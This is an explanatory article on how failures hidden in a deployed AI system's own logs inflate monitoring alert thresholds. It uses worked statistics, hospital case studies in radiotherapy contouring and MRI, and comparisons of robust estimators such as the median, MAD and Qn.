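# Setting alert thresholds for deployed AI systems from logs that contain failures

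## What is an alert threshold, and what do failures in the log do to it?

Organisations that deploy an AI system usually run a simpler program beside it, called a monitor, which reads the system's log and warns staff when something looks wrong. The monitor gives each record in the log a score, with higher scores for more suspicious records. The alert threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alert. A threshold that is too low produces so many alerts about a healthy system that staff stop reading them, while one that is too high lets failures pass unnoticed. Organisations usually set the threshold just above the ordinary scores in the system's own log. However, that log is often contaminated, meaning that it contains unmarked records from times when the system was failing. Thresholds estimated from a contaminated log tend to be too high, sometimes so high that the monitor misses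 nearly all failures of the kind already in the log.

### From a log entry to an alert

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on monitoring, describes a shopping site with a churn-risk model, which predicts which customers are about to leave. One input is the number of pages a customer has visited. The log shows a drop in visits by younger users, and the monitor raises an alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a database format without telling anyone, so that the model is now reading corrupted inputs.

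Suppose, with invented numbers, that the site runs its customers through the model in batches of 225 and logs one record per batch, with the time, the model version, the inputs and the predictions. In the training data, 10 per cent of customers had fewer than three page visits. The monitor scores each new batch by the percentage of its customers with fewer than three visits. While live customers resemble the training customers, the score averages 10, and chance alone gives it a standard deviation of 2 points, because √(0.1 × 0.9 / 225) = 0.02. When the format change wipes out some of the visit counts, the score jumps to around 20. With a threshold of 16, the monitor raises an alert on every batch that scores above 16.

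This score describes the inputs and does not measure whether the predictions were right. A batch from the week of the marketing campaign may score 18 even though the model worked properly. That batch is still a working record, meaning a log entry made while the AI system performed acceptably. A failing record is an entry made while it did not, whatever its score. Leest and colleagues cite practitioners who have seen harmless shifts set off alerts and failures occur without a visible shift. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that knowing when a model needs retraining without seeing the true outcomes is an open challenge, since only some shifts in the data make a model worse.

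Two rates describe how good a threshold is. The false-alarm rate, written α, is the share of working records that raise an alert. The detection rate is the share of failing records that raise one. Lowering the threshold can only raise both, so engineers usually decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and accept the resulting detection rate. A common threshold is the mean of the working scores plus three standard deviations. If those scores follow a normal distribution, 0.135 per cent of them, or about one in 741, lie above it. A site that logs a thousand batches a day would then get one or two false alarms a day.

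The three-standard-deviation rule comes from industrial quality control, where engineers plot a measurement over time on a control chart and draw limits around it. In Phase I of control charting, the engineer estimates the limits from past data. In Phase II, the engineer keeps those limits fixed and compares each new measurement with them. The Phase I data should come from a process that was running properly, so textbooks advise investigating any odd point and dropping it if it has a known cause. That is feasible with a few dozen samples from a lathe and a foreman who remembers when the tool broke. It is much harder with thousands of log records from a model whose mistakes nobody witnessed, and any error in Phase I affects every alert in Phase II.

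### Why clean logs are rare

Removing failures from the log requires knowing how the predictions turned out. For a churn model, this can take weeks, since a customer rated as safe in March may cancel in May. For some customers, the answer never comes. If the site sends a discount to everyone the model flags, and a flagged customer stays, nobody can tell whether the discount worked or the prediction was wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and finds that 15 of them describe this difficulty, in which true outcomes arrive late, never arrive, or are lost because someone acted on the prediction. Eight sources offer some remedy, mostly using a substitute signal in place of the outcome.

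Failures also go unnoticed when they happen. A model with corrupted inputs keeps returning predictions in the right format and at the usual speed, and often it goes wrong for only one group of customers, so the overall averages barely move. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. That figure comes from a different kind of system, and it excludes failures that neither people nor monitors reported, which are the ones that sit unmarked in a log.

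A test set is a poor substitute for the live log, even though the developers know the right answers in it, because it represents live use poorly. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. If the test scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, while live working scores have one of 2, the three-standard-deviation limit would be 14.5 instead of 16. The false-alarm rate would then be 1.2 per cent, nine times what the engineers intended. The engineers therefore return to the live log, even though it contains failures.

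### The log as a mixture

Statisticians describe a contaminated log as a mixture of two distributions:

F = (1 − ε) F₀ + ε F₁

Here F(x) is the share of all log records with a score of at most x, F₀(x) is the same share among working records, and F₁(x) is the same share among failing records. The failure share ε is the fraction of log records that are failing. The engineer wants a limit that depends on F₀ alone, such as the score below which 99.865 per cent of working records fall. A limit that encloses a stated share of the working scores, whatever their distribution, is called a reference limit. But the engineer sees only F in the log and, without further assumptions or information, cannot tell which part of F comes from F₀ or how large ε is.

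An example with round numbers shows how much damage this does. The log holds 1,000 records. Of these, 950 are working records with scores from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The other 50 are failing records with mean 20 and the same standard deviation, so ε is 5 per cent. On the shopping site, this would be a format change that went unnoticed for 50 batches. (Strictly, chance would spread those batches a little more widely than 2 points, but equal spreads keep the arithmetic simple.)

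An engineer who knew which records were failures would compute the threshold from the working records alone and get 10 + 3 × 2 = 16. The failing scores centre on 20, two standard deviations above that threshold, so 97.7 per cent of them exceed it, and the monitor would miss about one of 50 failing records.

Now suppose the engineer does not know which records are failures and uses the whole log. The mean rises only slightly, to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5, but the variance more than doubles. The distance between the two groups adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 10² = 4.75 to the ordinary variance of 4, giving 8.75 and a standard deviation of 2.96. The Gaussian limit, the mean plus three standard deviations, is then 10.5 + 3 × 2.96 = 19.4. About 38 per cent of failing scores lie below this limit, so the monitor misses them. False alarms drop to between one and two per million working records, so staff see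 few alerts, and almost all of them are justified.

### Masking

Half a point of the rise from 16 to 19.4 comes from the mean, and the rest comes from the standard deviation. Failing records widen the estimated spread so much that they no longer look extreme, an effect called masking. Its severity depends heavily on the failure share. The table keeps the same two normal distributions and changes only ε. Its last two columns show a different method, which sets the threshold at the log's 99.865th percentile.

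| Failure share of the log | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Detection rate | 99.865th percentile of the log | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean log) | 16.0 | 97.7% | 16.0 | 97.7% |
| 1% | 16.8 | 94.5% | 22.2 | 13.5% |
| 5% | 19.4 | 62% | 23.9 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 21.8 | 18% | 24.4 | 1.35% |
| 20% | 25.4 | 0.3% | 24.9 | 0.7% |

For the clean log, the detection rate refers to failures that arrive later. Failures hardly degrade the Gaussian limit when they make up 1 per cent of the log, but they make it nearly useless at 10 per cent.

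One might expect that worse failures would at least be easier to spot, and up to a point they are. With 5 per cent of failing records centred on 40 and not on 20, the Gaussian limit rises to 32, and nearly all of them still exceed it. At a failure share of 20 per cent the same change pushes the limit to 52.5, and practically none do. The turning point is at one tenth, and a short calculation shows why. Let d be the distance between the two means, and let it be so large that the ordinary spread within each group hardly matters. The mean of the log then lies (1 − ε)d below the failing scores, and its standard deviation is about d√(ε(1 − ε)). The failing scores exceed the limit only if

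(1 − ε)d > 3d√(ε(1 − ε)).

The distance d cancels, leaving ε < 1/10. Once failing records of this kind make up more than a tenth of the log, making them more extreme raises the limit faster than it raises their scores.

A single extreme record can do the same kind of harm. Adding one logging error with a score of 10,000 to 999 working records from the example raises the Gaussian limit from 16 to about 967. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad records that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, give the breakdown point of the mean as 0, which means that in a large log even a vanishingly small fraction of bad records is enough. The median, the middle value of the sorted scores, has a breakdown point of one half, which is why robust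 estimates are attractive.

### Why a percentile of the log does worse

An engineer who does not want to assume that scores are normally distributed may instead set the threshold at the 99.865th percentile of the logged scores. This is sensible on a clean log, though unreliable with 1,000 records, because the threshold then depends on the one or two highest scores. On the contaminated log, the highest scores all come from failing records, so the threshold falls in the upper tail of the failures' scores, at about 23.9, and the monitor detects only 2.7 per cent of failures.

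The figure follows from a general rule. Put the threshold t at the log's own (1 − α) quantile, so that at most a share α of all records lies above it. Under the mixture model, the records above t are either working or failing:

(1 − ε) × (share of working records above t) + ε × (share of failing records above t) ≤ α

The first term cannot be negative. Leaving it out gives ε × (detection rate) ≤ α, and therefore

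detection rate ≤ α/ε.

In the example this bound is 0.00135/0.05 = 0.027, and the threshold reaches it because practically no working record scores above 23.9. The bound holds for any F₀ and F₁, so neither a longer log nor a score that separates the two groups more cleanly can raise it. The engineer has asked for alerts on at most 0.135 per cent of the records, while 5 per cent of the records are failures, so even if every alert were for a failure, at most 2.7 per cent of the failures would trigger one.

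The bound applies only to failures like those already in the log when the engineer set up the monitor. The monitor has lost the ability to detect that kind of failure, but if a new and worse fault produced scores around 30, the threshold of 23.9 would still catch almost every case.

An engineer could allow more alerts by setting the threshold at a lower percentile, but would need to know ε, the share of failures in the log, to pick the right one. Here ε is 5 per cent, so the 95th percentile of the contaminated log works well. It is about 16.04, nearly the same as the limit from working records alone, and its detection rate is 97.6 per cent. If the log had been clean, its 95th percentile would have been 13.3, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 37 times the intended rate. If a tenth of the log had been failing records, the 95th percentile could have detected no more than half of them. Somebody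 who knew ε would already have learned a good deal about which records were bad.

### What current guidance recommends

Practitioners have little agreed guidance on monitoring. Drawing on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues identify a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods across every kind of monitoring, and they list how often to monitor as an open question. In the meantime, engineers write rules by intuition. Leest and colleagues give the example of an alert that goes off when the fraction of premium accounts changes by more than ten per cent, and they note that such decisions are often recorded only in chat threads or private notes. If nobody computed such a threshold from the log, failing records in the log cannot shift it, but it also has no known false-alarm rate. Leest and colleagues link thresholds set without knowledge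 of the application to alert fatigue.

Sidhu and colleagues also propose their own guidelines, which have no official status. The guidelines say that organisations should write down how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate and keep count of both. Organisations should also recalibrate thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after a model update, a change to a safety filter or a marked shift in the data. Recalibration is a reasonable protection against drift, a change over time in the scores of working records, but it does not protect against contamination and can make detection worse. If the failure share in the example doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between two quarterly recalibrations, and the engineer used the mean and standard deviation of each quarter's log, the threshold would rise from 19.4 to 21.8 and the detection rate would fall from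 62 to 18 per cent. The count of false negatives would reveal this only if somebody found the missed failures.

In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources report trouble with alert quality and threshold setting, and 19 propose remedies, mainly statistical drift detectors and adaptive thresholds. It is hard to say how well these remedies work, because of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine tested theirs in live production. Naveed and colleagues list finding a principled way to balance sensitivity against false alarms as an open problem.

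Their advice is more careful than a fixed schedule. Engineers may set a provisional threshold from historical data once someone has checked that the data still fit the current model, data pipeline, operating conditions and season. The engineers should then validate the threshold on data from a later period, and recalibrate it using alerts that staff confirmed or dismissed and a sample of cases that raised no alert.

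The last item matters most for a contaminated log. In a later month with the same mixture of records, the threshold of 23.9 would raise alerts on 0.135 per cent of them, as designed, so a validation that only counted alerts would find nothing wrong. Staff would confirm almost every alert, so the confirmed and dismissed cases would not reveal the problem either. It would show only in the records without an alert, nearly 5 per cent of which are failures. A random sample of a hundred of these records would contain about five failures, but somebody would have to find out how the cases turned out to identify them.

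## What happened when a hospital set limits from its own AI logs?

The Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, Netherlands, uses an AI system to outline organs on patients' scans before radiotherapy. In 2024 the hospital began monitoring the system with limits estimated from its live log. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the monitor detected one real decline, in the outlines of the upper arm bone after a software upgrade. The study did not measure the monitor's detection rate, so it is unknown how many failures it missed. The way the hospital set the limits would also have hidden some kinds of failure.

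### What the hospital logged

Radiotherapy staff need an outline, or contour, of the area to treat and of each organ that the beam should spare. The AI system draws a first version, staff correct it, and a radiation oncologist approves the finished plan. From 28 August 2024, the hospital automatically saved both the original AI contour and the approved one. Six months of logging produced 545 pairs of files with 3,093 contours. Each contour is one record, and its scores measure how much staff changed it. Unlike the shopping site, the hospital has something close to a true outcome for every record.

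A script computed four measures of agreement between the two contours:

- The volumetric Dice coefficient is twice the volume that the contours share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 1 for identical contours and 0 for contours that do not overlap.
- The surface Dice coefficient is the share of the two surfaces that lies within 3 mm of each other.
- The 95 per cent Hausdorff distance is the 95th percentile of the distances from points on one surface to the other surface.
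- The added path length is the length of outline that staff had to redraw, counted in voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan.

Low values are suspicious for the two Dice coefficients, and high values for the other two measures.

The approved contour is an imperfect standard for judging the AI's contour. The department had told staff not to spend long on corrections that make no difference to the treatment, so an unchanged contour may still be slightly wrong. Staff may also accept a bad contour because they trust the AI system too much (automation bias), in which case the log records the failure as perfect agreement.

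### How the hospital set the limits

Before using the AI system in daily work, the hospital had tested it on a small set of patients, a step called commissioning. Van Acht and colleagues did not base their limits on those tests because they judged that data from a controlled setting did not represent live use. Staff changed the AI contours less in daily work than during commissioning, although none of the differences was statistically significant. During commissioning, staff had to draw what they believed to be the true outline, and they probably took extra care. Limits based on those tests might have been too loose for the live system.

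The hospital first set the limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, then narrowed them to two to make the monitor more sensitive. It set limits separately for each organ and measure, and used this method only where the scores passed the Shapiro–Wilk test for a normal distribution. Where they failed, it used the median instead of the mean and set the limits at the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles, which lie two standard deviations from the mean in a normal distribution. Most sets of scores failed the test, partly because so many scores were perfect. For example, staff accepted 79 per cent of the left-lung contours without any change.

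A limit on single records can miss a small but lasting decline, so the monitor also uses rules about runs of consecutive records. The hospital adapted the first three of eight rules for reading control charts that the statistician Lloyd Nelson published in 1984.

| Purpose | Nelson's rule | Version used in Eindhoven |
|---|---|---|
| Find an outlier | One point outside the limits | One contour outside the limits on at least three of the four measures |
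| Find a shift | Nine points in a row on one side of the centre | The same, on at least one measure, with a tolerance of 0.5 per cent around the centre |
| Find a drift | Six points in a row that all rise or all fall | The same, on at least one measure |

### What the monitor found

The first rule flagged 93 outliers, or 3.0 per cent of all contours. Staff had made unusually large corrections to 88 of them and unusually small ones to five. The team investigated all 93 by hand and traced 12 to human error. The monitor also detected 16 shifts and one drift, in which the added path length for the brainstem rose seven times in a row without any lasting effect.

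Fifteen weeks into the study, the hospital upgraded RayStation, the planning software that contains most of its contouring models, from version 12A to 2024B. After that, outliers became rarer for the heart but more common for the humerus, the upper arm bone. The humerus had no shifts under the old version and four under the new one, and its moving average over 30 neighbouring contours went outside the limits. Staff noticed the same decline in their daily work, which is good evidence that it was real, but also means that they could see the problem without the monitor.

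The other 12 shifts were temporary and stayed within the limits, and many of them could be chance. If scores fell randomly above and below the centre, a new run of nine would begin at about one record in 512, because the score would have to change sides (probability 1/2) and then stay on that side for eight more records (probability 1/256). Long runs are rare for organs whose contours staff mostly left unchanged. The remaining organs supplied about 1,700 records, which would give roughly three chance runs per measure. Across four measures, chance would produce up to 13 runs if the measures vary independently, and fewer if they move together, as these probably do.

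### Which records set the limits?

The hospital set its limits from the monitoring log, and van Acht and colleagues do not describe removing any failures first. The six-month log included the 93 outliers, as well as contours from two software versions. If the hospital used all of it, its definition of normal already included the decline it wanted to detect.

The humerus result suggests that the hospital used less than that. The log held 67 humerus contours, and a limit at the 2.3rd percentile leaves only two of them below it, so the average of 30 could hardly be that low. Limits two standard deviations from the mean would not explain the result either. The average of a group that makes up a fraction p of the records can lie at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the overall mean, which is 1.1 for 30 out of 67. The humerus limits must therefore have come from a smaller set of records,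 probably ones from before the upgrade. Van Acht and colleagues say only that they fixed the limits at one point in time.

That date matters a great deal. Over the whole six months, the middle half of the humerus scores on the volumetric Dice coefficient spanned 0.58. Staff had left 39 per cent of the contours unchanged, so that range ran from 0.42 to a perfect 1.00. A quarter of the humerus contours, about 17, therefore scored 0.42 or less, either because the AI system drew them badly or because staff wanted something different. Limits set from the complete log would have flagged only two of these 17 on that measure. Van Acht and colleagues suggest updating the limits for rarer organs as records accumulate, and perhaps after a known shift. If the new version's contours are worse and nobody has fixed them, updating the limits after the shift would silence the alert.

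A clinic can test an upgrade without relying on a log. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* describes running a newer version of RayStation on the same patients that a clinic had used for its original commissioning. Because the patients are the same, any change in the contours must come from the software. This test would not catch a fault that begins between upgrades.

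### A fixed share of alerts

Van Acht and colleagues point out that the 88 outliers with large corrections make up 2.8 per cent of the log, more than the 2.3 per cent that a normal distribution would put beyond one limit, and they take this as a sign of sensitivity. But the limits are percentiles of the same log, so each measure puts about 2.3 per cent of an organ's records beyond the limit on the bad side, however good or bad the contours are. Four measures give 9.2 breaches per 100 records, and an outlier needs three, so up to 3.1 per cent of the records can be outliers, though rounding changes this a little for rare organs. A log full of poor contours could therefore produce the same 2.8 per cent as a log of excellent ones. If a tenth of the contours in such a log were failures, each measure could flag at most 23 per cent of them, by the α/ε bound.

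The limit on the good side is a perfect score wherever staff accept more than 2.3 per cent of contours unchanged, and no record can beat a perfect score. This explains why the monitor found only five contours with unusually small corrections. The monitor was meant partly to reveal automation bias, but it could not do so for the lungs, even with the rule about runs, because staff accepted most lung contours unchanged and so the centre line was also a perfect score. If staff had stopped checking lungs altogether, every new record would have sat exactly on that line.

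A single failure can also greatly lower the limit for a rare organ. The hospital calculated limits for any organ with more than ten records. With eleven records, the usual method of computing a 2.3rd percentile puts the limit about a quarter of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. Suppose one failed contour has a Dice score of 0.20 and the lowest of the other ten scores is 0.90. The limit is then 0.20 + 0.23 × 0.70 = 0.36, and a later contour with a score of 0.5 would not breach it.

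If none of the eleven records were failures, the limit would be too strict. The chance that the next working record scores lower than all eleven is one in twelve, or 8 per cent, several times the intended 2.3 per cent. Requiring three measures to agree removes some of these false alarms, but a record that scores low by chance on one measure often scores low on the others too. According to a review that Van Acht and colleagues cite, charts of individual records need a sample of 300. Only the heart and the two lungs had that many records.

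Van Acht and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test sensitivity (the detection rate) or specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). They examined the 93 outliers but not the other 3,000 contours.

### Where other medical monitors got their baselines

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) proposed control charts for medical AI in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two universities, then tried the idea on images in a February 2024 preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They took the baseline from training images of a known type. Their monitor scored each new image by its similarity to those images and raised an alert if the score was more than three standard deviations from the training mean.

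This baseline contained no failures, and the monitor caught 98 per cent of CT images taken from the wrong angle. It also raised an alert on about 15 per cent of the correct images, whereas a normal distribution would give 0.27 per cent. The scores may not have been normally distributed. Another likely reason for the extra alerts is that the network used to compute the scores had been trained on the baseline images, so it probably placed them closer together than new ones.

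The preprint also reports a simulation of 60 days with 100 CT images a day. The share of wrong images rose from at most 1 per cent in the first month to between 3 and 5 per cent in the second. A chart of daily averages raised an alert only on day 37 and then returned to normal. A cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations from day to day, raised an alert two days after the change.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) set limits from a log and then judged the same log by them, as the Eindhoven design risks doing. They tested a monitor for chest X-ray AI on old images from two British hospital groups. At the first, they scored 898 X-rays by how unusual they looked. They resampled these scores at random 1,000 times, took the 90th percentile each time and set the threshold near the top of those 1,000 values. The monitor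 flagged 78 images, or 8.7 per cent, and about 90 per cent of those had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. This shows that the score ranks images sensibly, but not that 8.7 per cent is the right share to flag, since the method would flag slightly under a tenth of almost any collection. The researchers could not repeat the analysis at the second group because the system deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before they had extracted it.

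Mehrens, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical process control to monitor use of a web‐based autoplanning tool*, set limits for an automatic radiotherapy planner from plans made for the purpose, using between 30 and 51 plans for each set of limits. They compared the planner's radiation doses with those from a clinic's own software, and left out differences beyond three standard deviations before calculating the final mean and spread. A fault that affects every baseline plan becomes part of the centre line, and Mehrens and colleagues warn that the limits cannot be expected to reveal mistakes in how a clinic first set up its software. They also warn that the limits are specific to each clinic.

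*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic in the United States monitors 17 radiology algorithms. The clinic uses logs from earlier years to set limits for counts, such as how often an algorithm runs each week. It bases limits for scanner settings and patients' characteristics on the data used to develop the algorithm, and the team may widen these limits once it has seen adequate performance under new conditions.

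The Royal Marsden hospital in London did the most to check its baseline. It uses AI to produce MRI scans of the rectum from shorter recordings. In *Quantitative image quality metrics enable resource-efficient quality control*, White, Shur and colleagues (2025) compared each AI image with a standard scan of the same patient and used the results from the first 50 patients to set limits. Radiologists had already scored the quality of those patients' AI images, and the scanners had no major updates during the study.

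White and colleagues then deliberately changed the images of 20 patients by reprocessing the raw data with stronger noise reduction, weaker noise reduction and an extra image filter. All the measures that compared the AI image with the standard scan responded to at least one of these changes, while measures of the AI image alone were much less sensitive. Radiologists rated the images clearly worse after weaker noise reduction and after the extra filter. They saw no significant change in overall quality after stronger noise reduction, although several measures still went outside their limits. An alert therefore means that the images have changed, and a radiologist still has to judge whether they are worse. To keep the comparison going, the hospital gives one patient per scanner per month an extra standard scan, which takes about six minutes.

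## Do the median and other robust estimates solve the problem?

Robust estimates solve most of the problem when failures make up less than about a tenth of the log. A robust estimate is a number, such as the median, that a minority of bad records can shift only by a limited amount. In the running example, when 5 per cent of records are failures, replacing the mean and standard deviation with robust estimates lowers the limit from 19.4 to 16.5 and raises the detection rate from 62 to 96 per cent. When 20 per cent are failures, the robust limit misses three in ten of them, and at 30 per cent it misses most.

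### The median and the MAD

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example in which five measurements of a length are 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, but someone records the fourth as 63.1. The mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, so a rule that flags anything beyond 2.5 misses it. That rule can never flag anything among five records, because no record in a sample of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 1.79 for five records and stays below 3 for ten or fewer.

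The median of the five values is 6.28 with or without the mistake. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is a robust measure of spread. It is the median of the distances between each value and the median, and here it is 0.03 in both cases. In a normal distribution, half of the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. The wrong value lies more than 1,200 of these scaled MADs above the median.

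The MAD has the same breakdown point as the median, one half, which is the highest possible because the good records have to be in the majority. On clean data, both are less precise than the usual estimates. Statisticians express this as efficiency, the variance of the usual estimate divided by the variance of the robust one. For large samples of normal data, Park and colleagues give an efficiency of 64 per cent for the median and 37 per cent for the MAD. An engineer using the MAD would therefore need about 2,700 clean records to estimate the spread as precisely as the standard deviation does from 1,000.

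### Why the limit is still too high

In the running example, the 50 failing scores lie at the top of the sorted log. The median of all 1,000 scores falls between the 500th and 501st, which is 52.6 per cent of the way up the 950 working scores, so the median is 10.13 instead of 10.

The MAD is too large for the same reason. Half of the log must lie within one MAD of the median. The failing records are all further away, so the interval must widen to include 52.6 per cent of the working records. The scaled MAD rises from 2.00 to 2.13, and the limit is 10.13 + 3 × 2.13 = 16.5. About a quarter of the excess over 16 comes from the median and the rest from the MAD.

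A longer log does not remove this error. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, prove that with one-sided contamination the median can stay wrong however large the sample grows. They also find that the MAD typically overestimates the spread. The Tukey estimator, which ignores distant records, gives the right centre if the bad records are far enough away and not too numerous. But it relies on an estimate of the spread to identify distant records, and a correct centre would lower the limit here by only 0.13.

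The table shows how the robust limit moves as the failure share grows, with the same two normal distributions as before.

| Failure share | Median | Scaled MAD | Median + 3 scaled MADs | Detection rate | Detection rate with mean + 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.03 | 2.02 | 16.1 | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| 5% | 10.13 | 2.13 | 16.5 | 96% | 62% |
| 10% | 10.28 | 2.29 | 17.1 | 92% | 18% |
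| 20% | 10.64 | 2.77 | 18.9 | 70% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 11.13 | 3.67 | 22.2 | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 11.93 | 5.63 | 28.8 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that bad records cannot push the limit arbitrarily high while they make up less than half of the log. The limit can still become unusable at a smaller failure share, as it does at 28.8, which is far too high to detect failures that score around 20.

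The guarantee is more useful when failures are severe, because the median and the MAD depend on how many records are extreme but hardly on how extreme they are. When a fifth of the log consists of failures centred on 40, the robust limit stays at 18.9 and catches nearly all of them, while the Gaussian limit of 52.5 missed them. The single logging error of 10,000 raises the robust limit by about 0.01, whereas it raised the Gaussian limit to 967.

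### Alternatives to the MAD

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and multiplying it by 0.7413 estimates the standard deviation of normally distributed data. It is easy to compute, but it becomes unreliable once a quarter of the records are bad.

Other estimates use pairs of records and are more precise on clean data. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the centre is the median of the averages of all pairs. The Shamos estimate of the spread is the median distance between the two records in a pair, multiplied by 1.0484. Qn, which Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux introduced in 1993, instead multiplies the first quartile of those distances by 2.2191. Nunkesser (2026) mentions in *Exact Online $Q_n$ Estimation* that the older value of this factor contained an error, which was also in an ISO standard but changes the result by only about 0.1 per cent.

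The last column below gives each estimate for the running example with 5 per cent failures. The correct values are 10 for the centre and 2 for the spread.

| Estimate | Breakdown point | Efficiency on clean normal data | Value with 5% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre: mean | 0% | 100% | 10.50 |
| Centre: median | 50% | 64% | 10.13 |
| Centre: Hodges–Lehmann | 29% | 95% | 10.19 |
| Spread: standard deviation | 0% | 100% | 2.96 |
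| Spread: scaled MAD | 50% | 37% | 2.13 |
| Spread: scaled interquartile range | 25% | 37% | 2.13 |
| Spread: Shamos | 29% | 86% | 2.25 |
| Spread: Qn | 50% | 82% | 2.22 |

Qn overestimates the spread by more than the MAD does, even though it looks like the best choice on breakdown point and efficiency together. Qn is calculated from the distances between pairs of records. When 5 per cent of records are failures, 9.5 per cent of pairs contain one working and one failing record, so the share of contaminated distances is nearly twice the share of failures in the log. For the mixture in the example, Qn still comes closer to the true spread on average when the log has fewer than roughly a hundred records, because its random error is smaller. With more records, random error matters less and the MAD is the better choice.

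Qn no longer takes too long to compute. A log of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs, but a program does not have to sort them all again each time a new record replaces the oldest. Nunkesser's program performs 127,000 such updates a second for a window of 201 records.

None of these measures of spread works when most scores are identical. In Eindhoven, 79 per cent of the left-lung contours had perfect scores, so the MAD, the interquartile range, Shamos and Qn would all be zero. Limits set at the median plus or minus three times the spread would then flag the other 21 per cent, which is every contour that staff had changed.

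### Simulated control charts with contaminated baselines

Researchers have tested robust estimates by simulating control charts whose Phase I data contain bad records. They usually report the average run length, the average number of samples until an alert. With limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, a chart of a healthy process should have an average run length of 370, because 0.27 per cent of normally distributed values lie outside those limits.

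Park, Ouyang and Wang (2022), in *Development of robust X-bar charts with unequal sample sizes*, simulated a chart that plots the mean of each new sample. In one set-up, the baseline consisted of 15 samples of ten values each, from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. They contaminated the baseline by adding 100 to one of the 150 values, then ran the chart on a healthy process, and repeated this 100,000 times.

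| Estimates behind the limits | Average run length, clean baseline | Average run length, one bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 369 | 15,166 |
| Median and MAD | 481 | 529 |
| Hodges–Lehmann and Shamos | 386 | 474 |

The bad value gives its own sample a standard deviation of about 32, which raises the average over the 15 samples from 5 to nearly 7. The limits widen and false alarms almost vanish, as in the running example. The long run length on a healthy process is no advantage here, because wider limits would also delay alerts about a real change. This simulation did not measure that delay. The median and MAD give an average run length of 481 even on a clean baseline because their estimates are noisy. Some simulated charts get limits that are much too wide, and their very long runs pull up the average.

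The same simulation shows a risk in combining samples of different sizes. With samples of 3, 10 and 17 values, the weighting that is best for clean data gives the largest samples the most influence. When the bad value fell in one of those, the average run length for the mean and standard deviation rose to about 66,000, compared with about 6,200 for an unweighted average. The robust estimates did well with the same weighting, with average run lengths of 540 for the median and MAD and 467 for Hodges–Lehmann and Shamos.

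In Alakent and Mutlu (2016), in *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts*, contamination had the opposite effect on false alarms. In one of their models, each baseline value had a 20 per cent chance of coming from a chi-square distribution, which is skewed and never negative, where working values came from a normal distribution centred on zero. At the heaviest contamination, the chart with conventional estimates raised a false alarm every 38.5 samples on average. The chart with Qn raised one every 364, close to the intended 370. (Their printed formula takes the median of the pairwise distances, which would make it the Shamos estimate, so it is not quite certain which of the two they simulated.)

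The difference arises because an S-chart plots the standard deviation within each new sample and has both a lower and an upper limit. Each limit is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation estimated from the baseline. If contamination doubles that estimate, both limits double, and some healthy samples with an ordinary spread fall below the lower one. The monitor in the running example has only an upper limit, so raising it can only reduce false alarms.

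Another of their results fits this explanation. They also drew the 20 per cent of bad values from a wider normal distribution with the same centre. At the heaviest contamination, the conventional chart raised an alert about a healthy process every 78 samples, but took 481 samples to detect a 40 per cent rise in the standard deviation, because the extra spread moved the samples back between the limits. One of the robust charts detected the same change after 288 samples, which is still slow.

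In a third model, all the contamination was in a fifth of the samples. Robust estimates within each sample then achieve little, because every value in a contaminated sample is bad. A robust average across the samples works much better, and cut the time to notice the 40 per cent rise from 471 samples to as few as 66. Many AI failures come in bursts like this, such as the format change that affected 50 consecutive batches on the shopping site. An engineer who estimates the spread separately for each day should therefore combine the daily estimates with a median rather than a mean.

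### Several scores at once

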